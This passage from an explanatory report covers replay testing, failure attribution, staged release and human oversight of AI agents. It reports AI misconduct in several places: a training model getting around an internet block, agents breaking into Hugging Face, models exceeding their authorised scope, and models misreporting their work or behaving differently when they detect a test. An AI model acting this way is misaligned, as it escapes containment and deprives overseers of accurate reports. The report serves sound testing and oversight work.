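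Their software can also switch from scripted replies to a real model in the middle of a conversation. The shop could script the coat conversation up to the point where the agent has read the policy, then let the old model continue in some trials and the new model in others. Both models would start from the same history, so differences in how they began the conversation couldn't affect the comparison.

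Kohl and colleagues recommend that when a customer complains, teams write a failing test from the recorded conversation before changing the agent. They report faster diagnosis in projects such as an assistant for drivers, but their evidence is qualitative, and they didn't compare teams that used these tests with teams that didn't.

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents software of the same name for testing a repair against a recorded failure. The software saves the input and output each time an agent calls a model, calls a tool or chooses where to send a task. A developer can then replay the run from the record without calling any models. In *cut-point replay*, some steps return their recorded outputs while others run with new code.

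One of the six recorded failures is a refund whose amount came from the order ID. The developer adds a cap to the refund tool. The test replays the model's recorded first reply, which still contains the wrong amount, and runs the new tool live. It passes if the cap blocks the payment. The other five failures are an invoice in the wrong currency, an order for 1,000 shares instead of $1,000 worth, an email to too many people, a payment to a substituted account, and the deletion of a production file.

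On all six, the tests failed the faulty code and passed both the repaired code and a harmless edit. Tests that used only recorded outputs failed all three versions, because the new code never ran and the old unsafe result came back each time.

Chawla and Koul then used mutation testing, making 192 small alterations to the repaired tools. Cut-point tests caught 51. Another 31 affected only details that the tests were designed to ignore, such as a status label. The remaining 110 changed nothing on the recorded inputs, so no test built from those recordings could have caught them. The shop's suite had the same gap when none of its late claims would have been handled differently under a deadline of 35 days instead of 30. None of the 141 alterations that the tests missed let the recorded unsafe action through.

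This demonstration is very small, with only three steps per incident and simulated replies instead of a real model. Chawla and Koul wrote the failures, repairs and tests together, so six successes out of six show that the mechanism works but not how often it would catch faults in real use. Chronicle is also better suited to changes in tools than to a change of model, because a new model may call a tool that the old one never called, and the record then has no output to return. Chronicle stops with an error if a recorded step occurs more or fewer times than before, but it doesn't detect changes in the order of steps.

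Restoring a saved state can also go wrong without raising an error. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) used a fixed script instead of a model in a test environment where tools failed at random. They saved 24 states and restored each one several times. The restored runs always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run for 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and for 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool failed. Saving that position removed every difference.

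A team that replays failures should therefore compare each replay with the original run as well as with other replays. It should compare the steps as well as the outcomes, because the final score never changed in this experiment and a check of outcomes alone would have missed the problem.

### Asking a model to find the failing step

Reading long transcripts is slow, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. In *automated failure attribution*, a model reads the record of a failed run and names the agent and step responsible. This is a narrower task than finding the cause of a regression. A model may correctly identify the step where the refund agent paid $100 without asking, but not which change to the system caused the error.

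Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, contains failure records from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. *AgenTracer*, which introduced a small model trained for this task, reports that the general-purpose reasoning models of the time generally scored below 10% accuracy and that its own model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet by up to 18.18%.

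Newer models do better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models by prompting them directly. The short records average 9 steps and the long ones 29.

| Model | Right agent, short records | Right step, short records | Right agent, long records | Right step, long records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
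| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

A random guess would find the right step about 11% of the time in a 9-step record and 3% of the time in a 29-step one, so these answers are better than chance. But even the best model chose the wrong step in roughly half of the short records and three-fifths of the long ones. The ranking is also uncertain, because the percentages for the long records are consistent with a test set of only 28 records, where a single record changes a score by 3.6 points.

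Part of the difficulty may be that a model's answers leave out information present in its internal activity. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on that activity in seven small open models. On the short records, the classifier for one Qwen model found the right step 48% of the time, while the model's own answers reached at most 14%. The method requires labelled training examples and access to the model's internals, which a company that rents its model doesn't normally have.

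*TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) cites gains of up to 76.5% in attribution when the record includes the agents' inputs and surrounding context rather than only their outputs. The shop should therefore save what each step received as well as what it produced.

High scores on these benchmarks can be misleading. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting an error. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that looked at each step in isolation. It found the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs from two of the benchmark's systems, evidently because the inserted errors had recognisable wording.

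In one of those systems, the agent's written reasoning also stopped at the error in almost every run. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these runs scored nearly 100%, but lost 31 to 99 points when the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error. Models without this training lost at most 9 points.

On a different benchmark, which mixes inserted errors with natural ones, a word-based classifier and GPT-4.1 both found 50.3% of the failures. The classifier found more of the inserted errors (66% vs. 48%), while GPT-4.1 found more of the natural ones (55% vs. 20%). The result on natural errors is more relevant to teams debugging mistakes their own agents make.

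Rerunning the agent tests a diagnosis better than checking whether it matches a label. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that someone who labels a failure from the finished transcript alone can't tell what caused it from what merely occurred alongside it. For example, if the agent read an outdated policy before paying the wrong amount, somebody has to rerun it from that point with the right policy and see whether the payment changes.

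Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a benchmark on this principle. It simulates the back office of an online retailer, with refunds, recalls and damaged stock. A model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action. The software restores the state just before that step, carries out the replacement, and lets the original agent continue five times. It also runs five continuations with the original action, because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second try without any help. The score is the difference:

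repair score = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

Across 62 failures that the agents repeated consistently, Grok 4.7 scored highest of 13 models, with 51.3 points. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and there were five failures that no model repaired. The agents that failed were deliberately small models, so failures of stronger agents may be harder or easier to repair.

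Canale and Soulis acknowledge that an action that repairs a run may not reveal the original cause. Replacing the $100 payment with a request for approval would probably fix the coat customer's claim and earn a high score. But the agent would still underpay the next customer with a $140 claim, because the new model and the new prompt would remain in place.

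## Staged release, monitoring and the authority to stop

The shop deletes the line about settling each claim in one conversation, keeps the new model and reruns all 400 cases. Even if this version meets every success criterion, it may still fail on claims unlike any in the suite, and the team will only see those once real customers use it. A staged release gives the new version to a small share of users first and increases the share only if results hold, so a fault affects few people before somebody stops the release.

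### From shadow runs to full release

| Stage | What it can reveal | What customers risk | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run beside the old version | Odd decisions on real claims | A second system processes their messages | A proposed payment that breaks a rule |
| Staff use of the public build | Faults of tone and judgement that no metric covers | Nothing | A fault that staff can reproduce, or a tester's objection |
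| 5% of customers | How people react when their own money is at stake | Any fault, though few people meet it | One unapproved large refund, or complaints above a preset limit |
| Waiting period at 5% | Harm that takes days to appear | The same faults for longer | A late signal, such as refunds that never arrived |
| 25%, then everybody | Rare faults, and strain on the tools | Any remaining fault | The same limits, followed by a return to the old version |

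In a shadow run, the new version receives the same live messages as the old one, but customers see only the old version's replies. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP01 Design multi-layered testing frameworks*, a guide for companies that build agents, includes this stage because a separate test environment can't fully reproduce the effects of real data and traffic. The drawback is that both versions must run at once.

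Shadow runs are awkward for an agent that pays out money. The shadow copy mustn't pay anybody, so the team gives it a stand-in refund tool that only records the request. The customer is also answering the old version's questions. If the old version asked for an order number and the new one would have asked for a photo, the customer's next message won't fit the new version's conversation. The team can get around this by comparing one step at a time, giving the new version the real history so far and recording what it would do next. The next comparison then starts from what actually happened. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on a related pre-release method, which forecasts misbehaviour by simulating deployment on internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

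In 2026, AI agents under test reached real systems outside their test environments, so a test with live tools needs containment and supervision. For the shop, containment means a copy of the order database, a fake payment service and no route to the open internet. Pan and colleagues suggest treating an agent like an untrusted service account, with restricted authority and checks it can't waive.

Supervision means someone receives the alerts and is allowed to act on them. On 20 September, a model in training at OpenAI got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run did not stop until about two and a half hours later.

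Staff use the agent next, and they should use the exact build that customers will get, as the caching fault in Claude Code showed. Even then, employees differ from most customers because they know the refund policy and phrase requests in ways the agent understands. The shop can make the test more realistic by giving staff real orders to return, including some whose return would break the rules.

When the new version goes to 5% of customers, the team should assign them at random and keep each person on the same version, so that nobody switches agents partway through a claim. The other 95% then serve as a comparison group over the same days. OpenAI's idea of inviting volunteers first is gentler, but volunteers probably tolerate more faults than a customer trying to get $60 back.

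The waiting period has to be longer than the slowest signal takes to appear. If the agent promises a refund within five working days, a customer can't know for a week that it isn't coming, so three days without complaints at 5% are weak evidence that payments are going through. Two weeks is a reasonable minimum here.

Returning to the old version, called a rollback, can take time. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o gradually, to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. During a rollback, the shop needs a stopgap, such as a switch that sends every refund to an employee. It also has to keep the old version working, which may be impossible once a supplier retires the old model.

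Before release, the team should rehearse a rollback with a claim in progress. If the coat customer's $140 request is waiting for approval when the shop switches back, the old version must read what the new one saved. Rollback also doesn't recover money or correct false promises, so to do that the team needs a log of which version handled each conversation.

### A fault in one session out of 2,000

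Suppose the new version pays twice when a customer sends another message while the refund tool is still running, and this happens in 1 of every 2,000 sessions. If sessions are independent, the chance that the fault appears at least once in *n* of them is

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)ⁿ

The chance of seeing the fault at least once is 22% in 500 test runs that resemble real traffic and 99.3% in 10,000 live sessions. Even a careful team that ran those 500 tests would probably not see the fault before release. If no customer interrupts in any of the tests, they cannot reveal the fault, however many times the team runs them.

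If the shop has 2,000 sessions a day, a staged release might go like this:

| Stage | Sessions so far on the new version | Chance that the fault has appeared | Expected double payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks at 5% | 1,400 | 50% | 0.7 |
| Two more weeks at 25% | 8,400 | 98.5% | 4.2 |
| One more week at 100% | 22,400 | Over 99.99% | 11.2 |

The small first stage is therefore poor at finding rare faults. At 5%, it would take 100 days to reach 10,000 sessions. But it limits the harm a fault does once it appears. If the team needs three days to notice a fault and roll back, about 6,000 customers use the new version in that time under a full release, compared with only 300 at 5%. The double payment would affect 3 further customers under a full release and almost none at 5%, a difference that hardly matters to a shop. A fault that affects 1 session in 50 would reach 120 customers under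 a full release and 6 at 5%.

None of this helps unless something detects the fault. The shop loses money on a double refund, and customers who receive $120 for a $60 kettle may not report it. Even if the fault instead left customers unpaid and one in ten of them complained, the chance of at least one complaint in 10,000 sessions would be only 39%. If an employee read 200 of the 10,000 transcripts, chosen at random, the chance that the sample contained the fault would be about 10%, and she would still have to recognise it. A query that looks for two refunds on one item takes almost no effort to run and checks every session. The team should write such a query for every rule that code can check, and have it stop the release automatically when a hard limit is broken.

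### Reading the live signals

For problems that no query can find, the shop must rely on several imperfect signals. Complaints come only from customers who notice a problem and mind it. They also rise after publicity, because people who have heard about a new agent look for faults in it. Anthropic says it eventually found the faults in Claude Code through users who sent reports with the product's feedback command or posted specific examples that engineers could reproduce. The shop can encourage such reports with a button that attaches the whole conversation and the version number.

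Reversals, where an employee overturns the agent's decision, are more reliable because someone has looked at the claim. But employees mostly see claims that customers dispute, and customers may dispute a wrong refusal but have little reason to dispute a wrong payment. An agent that pays every claim would therefore have few reversals and appear accurate. Auditing a random sample of paid claims corrects for this.

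Cost and tool errors show up within minutes and don't depend on opinion, but they are hard to interpret. A drop in errors from the policy tool may mean that an engineer fixed the tool or that the agent has stopped reading the policy. A rise in hand-offs to employees is just as ambiguous, because Pan and colleagues count a system as behaving reliably when it detects that it lacks support for a conclusion and passes the matter to a person.

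Sampled transcripts can reveal problems that the other signals leave out, such as a rude but correct refusal. Reading 100 a week at three minutes each takes five hours. Reviewers might choose half at random and half from risky sessions, such as those with large refunds or tool failures. They can estimate how common a problem is only from the random half.

Pan and colleagues also warn that a count of failures can't be turned into a rate without a record of how much the system was used. Counts are easy to misread in a staged release because use keeps growing. When the shop moves from 5% to 25% of customers, complaints may jump from 28 to 140 in two weeks, but if sessions rise from 1,400 to 7,000, the rate is still 2%. Failures can also arrive in clusters, so forty complaints after a payment outage are closer to one event than to forty separate ones.

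Small increases in complaints take time to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3%, the shop would need about 1,900 sessions on the new version, which would take almost three weeks at 5% of traffic. In two weeks, it could reliably detect only larger increases. If the team looks at the complaint rate every morning, it needs a sequential test here too.

Monitoring continues after everybody has the new version, since the model, the documents and the tools can all change later.

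### Turning an incident into tests

When the duplicate-payment query finds its first case, the team stops the release. Before repaying or blaming anyone, it records when the fault began, how many sessions the version had handled, which signal revealed the fault, and how long the team took to stop it. Reliability engineers keep such logs with the corrective action for each failure. The team then searches its stored records for other double payments and checks whether the old version ever made them.

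Next, the team adds a test case in which a customer interrupts while the refund tool is running. An engineer can fix that exact situation and leave a similar one broken, so the team also needs cases in which the customer interrupts during approval or writes from her phone and laptop at the same time.

Two tests ranked the same two OpenAI models in opposite order, which shows how much a result can depend on the situation tested. After OpenAI agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company built a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task goes beyond its authorised scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in public use, did so in 48% of cases, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran a different test with simulated cyber attacks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1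 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra carried out an unsanctioned attack in 29.2% of those runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The models rank in opposite orders on the two tests. The institute's runs also left out OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the models may have detected that they were in a simulation. Still, someone who saw only the results of the test based on the incident would have thought the newer model had stopped exceeding its scope.

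### Who may release, hold and roll back

"Human oversight" can mean as little as an employee who watches a dashboard and has no power over it. The useful version is a list of decisions with names attached. The shop might write this one:

| Decision | Who makes it | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the next stage | The release manager, if the version meets every criterion | Results, version numbers and date |
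| Hold a release because something seems wrong | Any tester or support supervisor, for up to three working days | What bothered them, with at least one transcript |
| Extend or lift a hold | The head of customer service | What the follow-up tests found |
| Waive a criterion once | The heads of customer service and finance together | The size of the miss, the reason and an end date |
| Roll back | Whoever is on duty | The time, the trigger and the time service returned to normal |

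Stopping a release requires less authority than starting one, because an unnecessary rollback at 3 a.m. usually does less harm than leaving a real fault in place until the manager wakes up. The release manager can't lift a hold, since she may have promised someone the launch date.

A waiver lets the shop release a version that fails a rule without changing the rule, whereas a dated amendment lets the team revise its criteria between comparisons. A waiver is sometimes justified. If a supplier will switch off the old model on Friday and the new version misses the overall margin by half a point, the alternative is no agent at all. Nobody may waive the approval rule for large refunds. If the new version breaks that rule, the shop should turn the agent off and let employees handle those claims. Every waiver should also have an end date, because otherwise everyone will treat it as the new limit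 within a few months.

The authority to hold a release is the contentious part, because it lets someone stop the release on evidence that nobody has quantified. But experienced testers notice things that no metric covers, usually before they can explain them. OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update even though some testers felt that something was off, which shows the danger of leaving this authority out.

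An unlimited veto is also risky. Some testers dislike any change, and others may use a hold to win an argument about something else. Objecting is safer for a tester than approving, because she will hear about every fault she let through but seldom about the customers who waited another month for a better agent. The three-day limit, the required transcript and the separate person who decides on extensions are meant to reduce these risks. During the hold, the team turns the transcript into test cases and runs both versions on them.

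### Keeping score of warnings

The shop can test whether testers' unease deserves this much power. Before each release, every tester writes down the probability of a serious problem within 30 days, what kind of problem she expects and what would confirm it. She records a prediction even when she has no concerns, because the shop can't count the problems she missed if it records only her warnings. Afterwards, two people who haven't seen the predictions decide whether a serious problem occurred.

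Suppose one tester's record after 40 releases looks like this:

| | Serious problem | No serious problem |
|---|---|---|
| **She warned** | 6 | 4 |
| **She didn't warn** | 2 | 28 |

Problems followed 60% of her warnings and 7% of the releases she was happy with. If warnings and problems were unrelated, a record at least this good would occur about once in 800 tries.

The probabilities themselves can be scored too, with the Brier score:

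*B* = (1/*n*) × Σ (*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

Here *n* is the number of releases, *p*ᵢ is the probability she gave for release *i*, and *o*ᵢ is 1 if a serious problem occurred and 0 if not. A lower score is better. If she wrote 60% for each of the ten releases she warned about and 5% for the rest, she scores 0.11. Her forecasts are then more informative than writing the average rate of problems here, 20%, every time, which would score 0.16.

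A warning can be worth acting on even if most such warnings are false alarms. If a serious problem costs the shop $20,000 and a three-day hold costs $2,000, a hold that reliably prevents the problem saves money on average whenever the probability of the problem is above 10%.

When a hold permanently stops a release, nobody learns what would have happened to customers. The follow-up tests and a longer shadow run give a partial answer, and the log should mark these results as weaker evidence. A shop that releases once a month would also need more than three years to collect 40 results, and the tester may have left by then. Early on, the details of each warning are more useful than the log's statistics.

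The log is useless if people are afraid to write in it, so the shop shouldn't tie the scores to pay or punish false alarms. OpenAI had a dispute about this sort of fear in October 2026, after it fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, and one wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

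### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

A month earlier, on 28 September, OpenAI had announced that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some internal tests the model didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

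Mint reports that the model had also improved, becoming less "lazy" when a task got difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. The shop's new agent had a similar problem when it paid $100 without waiting for approval. OpenAI didn't let the gain offset the loss, though it easily could have. The announcement came a day before its annual developer conference, an inconvenient time to withdraw a product.

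Outsiders know little about how the decision was made beyond the company's own account, which comes largely from an interview with *The Wall Street Journal*. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the *Journal*'s report didn't identify.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's summary that GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI also found that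 both models had become easier to talk into giving forbidden answers, and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 partly because of how the model reported its work, and seven weeks later released GPT-6.2, which was worse than GPT-6 Astra in at least one aspect of reporting. The two decisions could be consistent if the second decline was much smaller or the other improvements mattered more. But without the September scores and the pass mark, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 missed or whether OpenAI changed the standard.

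OpenAI also found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra could detect when it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, internal results will overstate how well it behaves, and monitoring of live use has to catch the problems those tests miss.

### What tired and hurried reviewers miss

At 2,000 sessions a day, with 50 large claims in every 1,000, the shop's employees have to review about 100 refund requests a day. If the agent gets 98 of them right, an approver may see 40 correct requests in a row and will probably skim the next one. This tendency to trust a machine's output is called automation bias, and Pan and colleagues list it among the human causes of system failures.

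The shop can measure how many errors approvers catch by slipping in requests that it knows to be wrong, with the payment disabled. If approvers catch 13 out of 20, their catch rate is about 65%, and the error rate after approval is roughly 0.7% instead of 2%. That is a worthwhile improvement, but approval is far from the perfect check it appears to be in a workflow diagram. Shorter shifts might help, and so might asking approvers to enter the correct amount before they see the agent's figure.

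Samples are often small as well. If an employee reads 200 random transcripts and finds no violations, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. Professional investigators face the same problem on a much larger scale. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

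Commercial pressure affects even a rested reviewer with plenty of data. GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Everyone involved would have known what a delay might cost, though this doesn't show that money decided the release date. California makes a stronger claim in a lawsuit it filed in November. Its attorney general accuses OpenAI of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

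### Outside evaluators

One response to commercial pressure is to bring in people whose careers don't depend on the launch. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and then OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this. Outsiders have usually tested only the finished model shortly before release, but some of the worst risks arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Many risks also depend on company procedures, such as whether monitors cover every use of the model, and evaluators can't check those procedures by testing the model alone.

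Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announces that the company has started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Accenture is an odd choice for an independent role because, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out, it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody in this role should have other significant business with the company under review.

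OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and its monitoring, while Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week review of how well the company's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. A team that wrote its own tests can seldom examine them with an outsider's detachment.

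Critics say the terms fall short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access he had offered. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of a team and choose which employees they may speak to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the assessors are good but the arrangement doesn't meet Altman's commitment, which seems fair.

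Control over publication has been just as contentious. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions. It reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek approval over whole reports. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any redactions limit its conclusions.

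Publishing a finding does not by itself stop a release. Apollo Research concedes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. The shop can run a small version by hiring an outside reviewer for two days each quarter. She should choose which conversations to read, send her report to the owner without the team's edits, and have the same right as any tester to hold a release for three days.
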